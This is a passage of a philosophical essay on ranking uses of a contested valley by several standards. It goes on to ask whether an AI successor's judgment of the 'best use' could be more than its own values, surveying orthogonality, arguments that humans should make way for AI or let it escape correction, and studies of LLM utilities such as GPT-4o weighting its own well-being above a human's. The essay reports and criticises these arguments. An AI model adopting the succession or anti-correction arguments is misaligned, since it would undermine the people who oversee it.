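| Household 2 | river | farm | river with boat |
| Household 3 | river with boat | river | farm |

If each household's welfare is a standard, the relaxed rule ranks the three plans in a circle. It ranks plan A above B because A is better for household 3 and not worse for the others. It also ranks B above C because of household 1, and C above A because of household 2. The stricter definition avoids this circle by leaving the three plans unranked. Under that definition, if two uses can't be compared on cultural continuity, neither is robustly better, even if one is better on every other standard.

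### Potatoes, wheat and fuel

Even for people who care only about food, the best crop depends on whether they measure calories or protein. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* uses 2017 to 2019 yields from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, in which sugar beet gives the most calories per hectare and soybeans give the most protein.

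Countries can also rank differently under different standards, because people don't eat everything that farmers grow. Faunalytics' *Redefining Agricultural Yields* summarises an older worldwide analysis that compared how many people a hectare of crops could feed with how many it did feed.

| | People a hectare could feed | People it fed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.1 | 5.4 |
| China | 13.5 | 8.4 |
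| Brazil | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| India | 6.5 | 5.9 |

American cropland was the best of the four by what it could have provided but third by what it did provide, slightly behind India's. The gap comes from crops used for animal feed and fuel. More recent figures in Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?* show that this gap is still large worldwide. Livestock eat 40% of cropland's calories and return only 5% of the total as meat, dairy and eggs. Another 15% go to biofuels and other nonfood uses, so only half are available as food.

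Even for a single crop, whether yield growth is speeding up or slowing down can depend on how it is measured. In *Yield growth patterns of food commodities*, Baffes and Etienne (2024) report that maize yields grew by 2.6% a year in 1961–71 and 1.7% a year in 2011–21. But the amount added each year rose from 203,000 to 324,000 kilocalories per hectare, because the later percentage applied to a much higher yield. Baffes and Etienne use calories rather than prices to combine different crops, partly because prices fluctuate so much that the result can depend on the years chosen.

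Some conflicts disappear when one standard can be converted into another. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, consider how New Zealand could feed itself if a catastrophe cut off imports. Feeding the whole population would take about 84,000 hectares of potatoes, 117,000 of wheat, or 642,000 of land producing only milk, so potatoes save the most land. But a hectare of potatoes needs 118 litres of biodiesel, while a hectare of wheat needs only 43. The potatoes would need about 9.9 million litres in total and the wheat about 5 million, so wheat saves fuel.

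Farmers could grow the fuel, however, since a hectare of canola yields 1,228 litres. With the canola fields included, the potatoes need about 92,000 hectares and the wheat about 121,000, so potatoes are the better use after all. This comparison works only because farmers can use land to make fuel. The same method couldn't weigh extra wheat against an old burial ground, because wheat can't be used to make one.

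Dairying does very badly on land use but much better in *Food and nutritional security requires adequate protein as well as energy*, which adjusts for protein quality and compares systems that produce all year round. In that analysis, farms that mix dairying with crops feed the most people.

### Preferences in place of standards

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008) bases its account of "better" on people's overall preferences instead. One option is better than another if it is ranked higher in every preference ordering that reason permits for someone familiar with the options. Two options are equally good if every such ordering ranks them level, and incomparable if no such ordering ranks them at all.

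Looking for what several orderings have in common is an older idea. Rabinowicz notes that the economist Amartya Sen has argued for an "intersection approach" since the 1970s. Sen starts with orderings that reflect different value commitments, or different aspects of the things compared, and counts one thing as definitely better than another when all the orderings agree that it is. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves others unranked. In Sen's version, only this result has gaps. Rabinowicz also allows gaps in a person's own preferences, because otherwise the model couldn't distinguish parity from incomparability.

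It matters whether the orderings stand for single aspects or for whole preferences. Suppose one car is slightly slower than another but far more comfortable. If the better car had to be better in every aspect, the comfortable one could never qualify, however small the difference in speed. Rabinowicz finds it counterintuitive to rule out such trade-offs. An ordering in K avoids the problem because it already takes both speed and comfort into account. If reason requires everyone to prefer the comfortable car, it is better despite being slower. One use of the valley could therefore be better than another without being robustly better on a list of standards.

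Partial agreement about weights can also settle some comparisons. Suppose the parties agree only that each of the four standards deserves at least a fifth of the total weight. Wheat then gets 40 points from the four fifths that are fixed, and the reservoir gets 30. The reservoir does best against wheat if the remaining fifth all goes to revenue, and it still loses 46 to 44. Wheat therefore beats the reservoir on every weighting the parties allow, although the existing use, wheat and the hardware stay unranked against each other.

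Unlike a robust ranking, this result depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every revenue score would not change how the uses rank by revenue, but the reservoir would then win by 72 to 58 with the same weights. The parties would therefore have to agree on the scales as well as the weights.

### Poisoned ground

Kolers treats contaminating soil with uranium tailings and destroying mountains for coal as misuse of land. Tailings are the radioactive waste left after a mill extracts uranium from its ore, and in mountaintop mining, a company blasts away a summit to reach the coal underneath. Most people would probably agree that calling these practices misuse is more than a matter of taste.

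However, neither is robustly worse than leaving the land alone. The mine earned revenue, and the untouched forest would probably have earned much less, so the forest does worse on at least one standard as long as S includes revenue.

A more careful mine may not be better on every standard either, because containing tailings costs money and may leave the company with less revenue. If the standard is the income of everybody the mine affects over two centuries, the careless mine could easily do worse, since somebody will have to pay for the damage. But the company can answer that it never agreed to replace its own revenue with that standard.

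Rabinowicz's model can handle this case better. Perhaps no reasonable person who understood the facts could prefer a few years of revenue to ground that people can safely use for centuries. If so, every ordering in K ranks the forest higher, and the forest is better even though it earns less. This is probably close to what people mean when they call such mining misuse. But it rests on a judgement about how much revenue matters, which the company may reject.

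Kolers's own concern is the miners' claim to the land. The damage could undermine that claim even if the mine were the better use by some standard.

People rarely propose pointless destruction, because somebody usually expects to gain from a plan. The clearest real cases of a use that is worse on every standard may be outcomes that nobody chose, such as a common that herders overgraze until it supports fewer animals. Once the early gains have gone, the ruined pasture may be worse for food, income, welfare and the herders' way of life. Rankings that hold on every standard are useful in such cases, but disputes over valleys are seldom so clear-cut.

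### Who draws up the list

Suppose an official leaves present users' welfare and cultural continuity out of S. The existing use then scores 10 on both remaining standards, while wheat scores 30 and 90 and the reservoir scores 70 and 60. The official can truthfully report that wheat and the reservoir are both better than the existing use "on every standard considered". The hunters would have to object to the choice of standards, because the arithmetic is correct.

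Adding standards has the opposite effect. Philosophers often use making paperclips as an example of a pointless goal. Suppose the fifth plan would destroy the valley by stripping out its iron to make paperclips that nobody will use. If S includes "paperclips produced", destruction beats the other four plans on that standard, so none of them is robustly better than destruction any more. For any ranking, someone could invent a standard that undoes it in the same way, so S can't include every conceivable standard.

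Hedden and Muñoz offer a way to exclude the paperclips by defining a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, to which overall value is responsive. A heap of unwanted paperclips doesn't seem to make anything better, so the number of paperclips isn't a dimension. They admit the definition is a bit fuzzy. It also relies on a prior idea of what is good, and a being that valued paperclips for their own sake could use the same definition to exclude calories.

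Restricting the list to rational preferences doesn't remove the difficulty. Rabinowicz requires each ordering in K to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Ranking plans by how many paperclips they produce meets this requirement. To keep this ordering out of K, one would have to say that caring only about paperclips is irrational in itself, however consistent it is. That may well be right, but it is a claim that some preferences are mistaken whoever holds them, and the robust approach was supposed to avoid such claims.

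The parties could instead list only their own standards. Nobody would then have to judge whether those standards were genuine, and a robust ranking would be one that no party had grounds to reject. This is probably the best use of the idea in negotiations. But the ranking would hold only among those parties, and a newcomer with a different standard could overturn it.

### When the standards vote

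A planner might try to combine several rankings into one without choosing weights, for instance by counting each standard as one vote and following the majority. *Sources of Transitivity* traces a version of this idea to a 1954 paper by May in which dimensions of preference replace voters.

Ranking the valley's uses by a majority of standards can produce a cycle. If we leave out present users' welfare and apply the other three standards, the scores in the first table put hardware ahead of wheat on revenue and continuity, wheat ahead of the existing use on revenue and calories, and the existing use ahead of hardware on calories and continuity. This is Condorcet's paradox, which is better known from elections.

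The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words whose use depends on several dimensions. If there are at least three uses and a finite number of standards, but more than one, no rule for ranking the uses overall can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule takes account only of the order in which each standard ranks the uses.
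- The overall ranking covers every pair of uses and is transitive, so it never goes round in a circle.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every standard ranks one use above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two uses depends only on how the standards rank those two, whatever other plans are available.
- No single standard always prevails regardless of the others.

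Majority voting breaks transitivity. Ranking by price alone breaks the last condition, because one standard decides everything. Awarding points for first, second and third place makes the ranking of two uses depend on which other uses are available, so someone could change the result by proposing a use that had no chance of winning.

The theorem doesn't apply to weighted totals, because they use more than the order in which each standard ranks the uses, but they need units that can be compared between standards. A planner could multiply the scores instead. This requires each scale to have a true zero but no common unit, since changing dollars to cents would multiply every product by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. In the valley, the hardware scores zero for calories and the reservoir scores zero for continuity, so both products would be zero, the same as for destruction.

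Standards are also hard to combine if they use different kinds of scale. Revenue is measured in dollars, but we may only be able to rank uses by cultural continuity. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, by Hedden and Nebel, discusses Anna Khmelnitskaya's proof that some plausible-looking conditions on combining such scales cannot all be met. Leaving the decision to one person would not help either. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that if people have no universal scale of value, Arrow's theorem severely limits how rational an individual's choices can be.

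The remaining possibility is to leave some pairs unranked. Robust ranking does this and meets all of Arrow's other conditions. There may then be no option that is at least as good as every alternative, which Rabinowicz calls an optimal option. But any finite set of options contains at least one that is maximal, meaning that no alternative is better. By the scores in the first table, the existing use, wheat, the reservoir and the hardware are all maximal, and none is optimal. The planner can rule out destruction, but has to choose among the other four by some other means, such as a vote, a bargain or deference to the people who live there.

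## Whether an AI successor's standard would be more than its own values

Suppose an AI successor offered to choose among the valley's remaining uses. It has read everything written about the place, can predict the effects of each plan better than any engineer, and reports that computing hardware would be the best use. People who accept this are probably impressed by its intelligence. Whether they should be depends on how it ranked the uses.

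An AI successor's standard for "better use" might reflect only its own goals. In that case, an equally intelligent system with different goals would rank the uses differently. More time to think would improve the successor's plans without changing its goals.

An AI successor might instead be repeating the values of its makers and training data. Its ranking of uses should then resemble something people have already written, and should change if its makers train it on other text or reward other answers. Systems with similar training should agree, whether or not they are right.

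An AI successor might have found a standard that doesn't depend on who is judging. If so, capable systems that started with different goals and training should move towards the same ranking of uses as they reason, even where it conflicts with their original goals. They should also be able to give reasons that persuade minds unlike their own.

These explanations can overlap. Human writing may contain the correct standard, so a system could be repeating its training data and still be right. But we would then need evidence for the standard besides a machine's repeating it.

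### Sand, pi and paperclips

The case for expecting peculiar goals starts with the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating the digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end.

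Part of the case for the thesis rests on David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. A machine could know exactly how much the hunters would grieve for their graves and still have no desire to prevent it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, a strong enough desire for paperclips might override them. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them.

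The thesis is about which minds are possible. It rules out concluding that a system's final goals are better than ours just because it is far more intelligent than we are. It doesn't predict that companies will build a machine whose overriding goal is making paperclips, and they will presumably try not to.

Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means. Energy, matter and computing power help with nearly any large project. A paperclip maker, a calculator of pi and a machine devoted to human happiness might therefore all want the valley. Their agreement would show that land is useful, but not what the best use of it is.

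### Why capable reasoners might agree

Many moral realists have expected good reasoning to lead people to agree about morality. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, not just humans. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational, and that fully rational agents would converge in what they want. Derek Parfit hoped that people would largely agree about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

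Parfit challenges the idea that no final goal can be irrational. He imagines a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Monday. He knows that Tuesday's agony will hurt just as much, so he has made no factual mistake, and he may plan well. Yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, ends can be irrational as well as means, and a better reasoner might find mistakes in human ends that humans have missed.

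A successor's ranking would then deserve some trust even from people who couldn't follow its reasoning, much as most of us accept theorems whose proofs we can't read. This is the most attractive version of the claim that an AI would know better. It is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include the ability to recognise that an end is mistaken. So the two sides could agree about a successor's ability to plan and still disagree about whether it could recognise mistaken ends.

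Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question that definition in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). In their view, a standard argument that AI might destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that machines will surpass us and escape our control. It refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, refers to instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if they use the same sense, at least one premise is false.

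This warning against switching between the two senses is fair. A system that could do everything a human can do could surely ask, "Should I be making paperclips?", but being able to ask doesn't settle the answer. The system would have to assess its goal by some consideration, and if it cared only about paperclips, it might notice that changing its goal would lead to fewer of them. Müller and Cannon would probably say that this isn't full reflection. That may be right, but a system could also escape human control through planning ability alone, without reflecting in the fuller sense.

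Even if the realists are right and the successor finds the correct standard, that standard might not favour the successor. If Kant was right, the successor would have to treat the hunters as ends in themselves and could not use them merely as a means to better hardware, so it might conclude that it should leave the valley alone.

### What a better planner adds

If the farmers ask a capable machine for more food, it might breed better wheat and drain the flat ground. The hunters could instead ask it to protect their way of life, and it might map every grave, restore the river and keep the ploughs out. The same intelligence would do either job more effectively than people could, and the two valleys would be very different only because the requests differed.

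If someone asked for the best use without naming a standard, the machine would have to guess which one the person had in mind or apply its own. More computing power might make the guess about what that person wants more accurate, but it wouldn't establish what everyone should want.

Intelligence does help people think about ends in some ways. The farmers may want wheat because they believe nothing else can feed their children, and a machine could show them that the river would feed more people if they managed its fish. The city's officials may find that they wanted revenue only to pay for schools. A good planner could also design a plan nobody had thought of that stored water upstream and spared the graves. These are strong reasons to consult such a machine but much weaker reasons to adopt its final goals, because in each case people judge the result by something they already cared about.

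### The case for making way

Some people who would welcome succession don't rely on a machine's judgment. Shiller starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't make ourselves slightly better off if future generations would fare much worse as a result. Our choices, such as those about climate policy, also affect who will exist, so the principle seems to rest on one possible generation faring worse than another, rather than on any particular person being worse off. He argues that we should therefore also bring about the better-off generation when doing so requires little sacrifice, and that generation might be artificial.

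The argument assumes that artificial minds could have everything that matters morally, including consciousness, and that their designers could leave out human vices and the miseries of ageing. One objection is that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. Shiller replies that designers could include them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had just the right amount of misery. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied, and that a small number of humans could survive in a few communities.

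Shiller invites readers who can't accept his conclusion to say which assumption they reject. But he suspects that much of the resistance comes from attachment to our own species, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

This is an argument from welfare, a standard that humans have long applied to each other. It succeeds only if welfare matters as much as Shiller thinks and artificial lives would contain more of it, whatever the artificial creatures believed. A successor that cited it might just be repeating a human philosopher's argument.

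Another argument appeals to freedom. Its supporters distinguish a violent takeover from a peaceful decline in human influence, which they compare to the decline of landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats' share of wealth and power fell, but many lived as well as before or better. Humans might likewise own a shrinking share of a much richer world.

On this view, an AI with sophisticated preferences should have the same freedom as grown children, who may acquire wealth and power and use them for purposes their parents dislike. Denying it that freedom because it is made of silicon would be arbitrary. Supporters compare this to genetically engineering people to serve their parents and "correcting" them whenever they developed wishes of their own, which would horrify most of us. Supporters accept that caution may justify temporary restrictions, but they don't consider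 it a fault in itself for an AI not to share human preferences.

This would entitle the AI to buy the valley on the same terms as the technology company, but it wouldn't show that hardware was the better use. The comparison with children also has a weakness, because parents can't choose their children's final goals, while whoever designs an AI might choose its goals or make a million copies of it. Giving such a system full freedom could mainly benefit its designer.

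### Watts and complexity

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, offers a standard that seems independent of human preferences. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describe life and civilisation as ways in which matter captures usable energy and puts it into further growth. They believe that physics favours systems that do this well. They conclude that humanity should help this process by building more powerful technology, and should not insist that the resulting intelligence be biological.

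Supporters often measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation using P watts has the rating K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a rating of about 0.73. Using ten times as much power would add 0.1. By this measure, the hardware is almost certainly the best use of the valley.

Even if everyone gets the same reading from a meter, it doesn't follow that everyone ought to care about the reading. A standard based on watts is appealing because a watt is the same in every culture and a machine could measure it as well as a person, but calories and square metres are also the same in every culture.

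The use that scores highest on a measure such as energy release is not always attractive. Burning the valley's forest would release in days the energy that the trees had stored over decades. An accelerationist could answer that the energy has to go into something worthwhile, such as growth or intelligence, instead of escaping as heat. That is a better standard, but it depends on a judgment about what is worthwhile.

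Complexity has the same difficulty, and there are several ways to measure it. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed using the rate at which energy flows through a system per unit of mass. A human brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts uses roughly 14 watts per kilogram. A 3,000-watt kettle that weighs 2.7 kilograms when full uses about 1,100 watts per kilogram, which makes it nearly eighty times as complex as the brain by this measure. Another measure is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pattern, and random noise scores higher on it than a novel of the same length. Anyone who excludes kettles and noise because their complexity isn't the interesting kind needs a standard for what is interesting.

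The claim that physics favours energy use also doesn't show that an AI successor's standard would be more than its own values. Physics favours landslides too, but people who live under a steep slope are right to build a wall. If the tendency towards energy use is irresistible, our support is unnecessary, and if we can resist it, we still have to decide whether we should.

### Taking the human side

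*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that we don't need a neutral reason to prefer humanity. It criticizes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who it says believes we should step aside for more capable machines as parents make room for their children. The essay replies that people don't value intelligence for its own sake. It argues that a book of wonderful theorems in an empty universe would be worthless, because a book needs a reader to have value. It also says that justification has to stop somewhere and may as well stop at human life.

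The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related argument in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent aliens who understood us very well and who concluded that the universe would be better if they managed or removed us. Williams thought a human told this could reasonably answer by asking which side the speaker was on.

A supporter of the successor can reply that human standards are as partial as any machine's. Shiller's comparison with racism supports this reply, since racists also decline to give reasons beyond belonging to the group. The LessWrong essay answers that racism is wrong because it diminishes other humans, which assumes that moral concern should extend to all humans and no further. But its author would also welcome peaceful, artful aliens and thinks that many animals share the hard-to-define "people-y" qualities that make humans worth caring about. That sounds more like a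 standard that humans happen to meet than like loyalty to a species, and a machine might meet it too.

Loyalty is still a better defence than its critics allow. To call a preference for humans an objectionable bias, Shiller needs to identify a standard it departs from, such as impartial welfare, and show that humans are bound by it. If all standards are partial, so is the successor's, and it can't appeal to neutrality to make the humans give way. But if humans may favour humans simply because they are human, a machine may presumably favour machines, and neither is making a mistake. The hunters would then have a reason to keep the valley, but no argument that the successor had to accept.

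Letting a newcomer's claims count automatically would also create a practical problem. One commenter on the essay imagines somebody building a trillion minds designed to suffer unless the government adopts a certain policy, and calls this moral blackmail. Whoever could build such minds could decide what the world's resources were for. Even someone who cares about every being's suffering would need a rule about creating them, much like the limits on reproduction discussed earlier for super-beneficiaries.

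### Ten American lives

The arguments so far concern machines that nobody has built, but researchers can examine the values that existing language models express. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and required it to answer "A" or "B".

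The researchers repeated each comparison in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

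If a model answered at random, no such utilities could predict its answers. In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of the comparisons not used for fitting, against 50.3% for random answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.

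The researchers estimated how a model would trade one good for another by varying the quantities and fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each good, where N is the quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a given country. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. Its choices also seemed to rank its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may give the answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's.

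Such rates are quite sensitive to the fitted curves. If, to use invented numbers, a is 0.5 for both countries and Japan's curve lies 1.15 higher, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one. If the gap between the curves is half as large, the rate is about three to one. The ratio is inferred from many answers, and the model may never have chosen one Japanese life over ten American ones.

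The question is also slightly odd because it presents the options as observations about the world. Someone who hears that a child has been saved from a terminal illness also learns that a child was ill, so a preference between two pieces of news isn't always a preference about whom to save.

Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that ranked lives by nationality, but an unintended value can still come from the training data rather than being peculiar to the machine. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resembled each other more, and they suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text. They also showed that training can easily change such values. When they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Both findings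 fit the second explanation best, but they don't refute the third, since training could also teach a system to deny a truth it had found.

### The same question in a school essay

To test whether the rankings depended on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of computer code. The rankings stayed much the same.

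Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are more sceptical. They asked five leading models survey questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the answers in reverse order. This often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. They also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when indifference is an allowed answer.

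That last change also matters for the valley. A model that must choose between A and B can't answer that neither is better. Mazeika and colleagues think a model shows indifference by always picking the same letter, whichever option it labels, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split. They then have to treat the two outcomes as equal, but people who find neither law nor music the better career don't think the two are equal. A forced choice may therefore produce a single scale of value partly because it allows no other kind of answer.

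Other tests have found less consistency. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models trade-offs designed for AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on variants of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Changing the prompt moved the results by 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper concludes that no wording gives special access to what a model is disposed to endorse.

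The most detailed replication, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026), asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 50 outcomes. The models compared them either with no particular task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The models' broad ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts. The rank correlation between pairs of contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order, so models generally preferred saving lives to receiving money, and money to debt, whatever they were writing. The finer order was much less stable, with about 61% of outcomes changing rank significantly between at least two contexts.

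Trhlik and colleagues defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Some pairs varied far more, partly because the ratio is unstable when either utility is near zero, so the median is the better guide.

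When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. If greater capability were bringing models closer to a single correct set of exchange rates, one would expect more capable models to be less sensitive to context, not more, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

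In a separate comparison of countries, all five models shifted in the same direction when the task changed, giving poorer countries better ratings in video scripts and richer ones better ratings with no task. Trhlik and colleagues think the shift probably comes from training text, because different kinds of writing express different values. But a model might also adjust to what it infers the user wants, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

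A stable ranking might still have no influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

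Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. They did worse when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful.

So the forced choices reveal a pattern in a model's answers, but the model doesn't seem to pursue that pattern as a goal, at least in these tasks. This counts against treating GPT-4o's exchange rates as the plans of a future ruler. It doesn't show that later systems will lack goals, and neither of the June studies included the strongest models available by the end of 2026. A model that makes decisions about land could also act on its rankings without trying any harder.

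### Several copies of the morning paper

A moral realist might find the broad agreement between models encouraging. Models from American, French and Chinese companies mostly rank saving a life above receiving some money, perhaps because saving a life is in fact better.

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure a story is true. The copies would agree even if the story were false. Agreement among models trained on much the same text is similarly weak evidence that they are right.

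Suppose a question has five possible answers, and two models would agree 90% of the time if both had found the truth. If they would also agree 90% of the time when merely repeating the same text, their agreement is no evidence that they have found the truth. If they had learned from unrelated texts and merely repeated them, they might agree only 20% of the time. Agreement would then multiply the odds that they had found the truth by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

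A stronger test would therefore begin with systems that had as little in common as possible. Researchers could train some on text from different cultures, train others on text with the moral arguments removed, and give the systems different final goals. Each system would rank the possible uses of many invented valleys, study the facts and reason for a long time without contact with the others, and then rank the uses again. The researchers would have to publish their criteria for convergence beforehand. They should also include cases in which the system itself would gain nothing, because otherwise the systems might agree only on uses that would give them more hardware.

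The experiment would need controls. Systems that began with different guesses should converge on mathematical problems. If they didn't, the test would be too weak to detect convergence on anything. They should not converge on matters of taste, such as the prettiest colour for a roof, and if they did, the likely cause would be their common design. The researchers could also train an arbitrary prejudice into every system, such as one against north-facing valleys. If long reflection didn't remove the prejudice, agreement on other questions would deserve little trust.

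The most impressive result would be if systems trained towards opposite goals gave those goals up for the same new ranking, then used arguments to persuade hunters and farmers who had initially opposed it. This would be evidence for a judge-independent standard, but not proof, because the systems would all still be products of human engineering and of training that rewards success at tasks. Such training could give them shared values for reasons unrelated to truth, much as Street thinks natural selection did with ours.

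If the systems' rankings continued to differ according to each system's training, the successor's claim to know better would lose most of its support. A realist could still say that some of the systems had reasoned badly, but would have to identify the mistake without assuming which ranking was correct.
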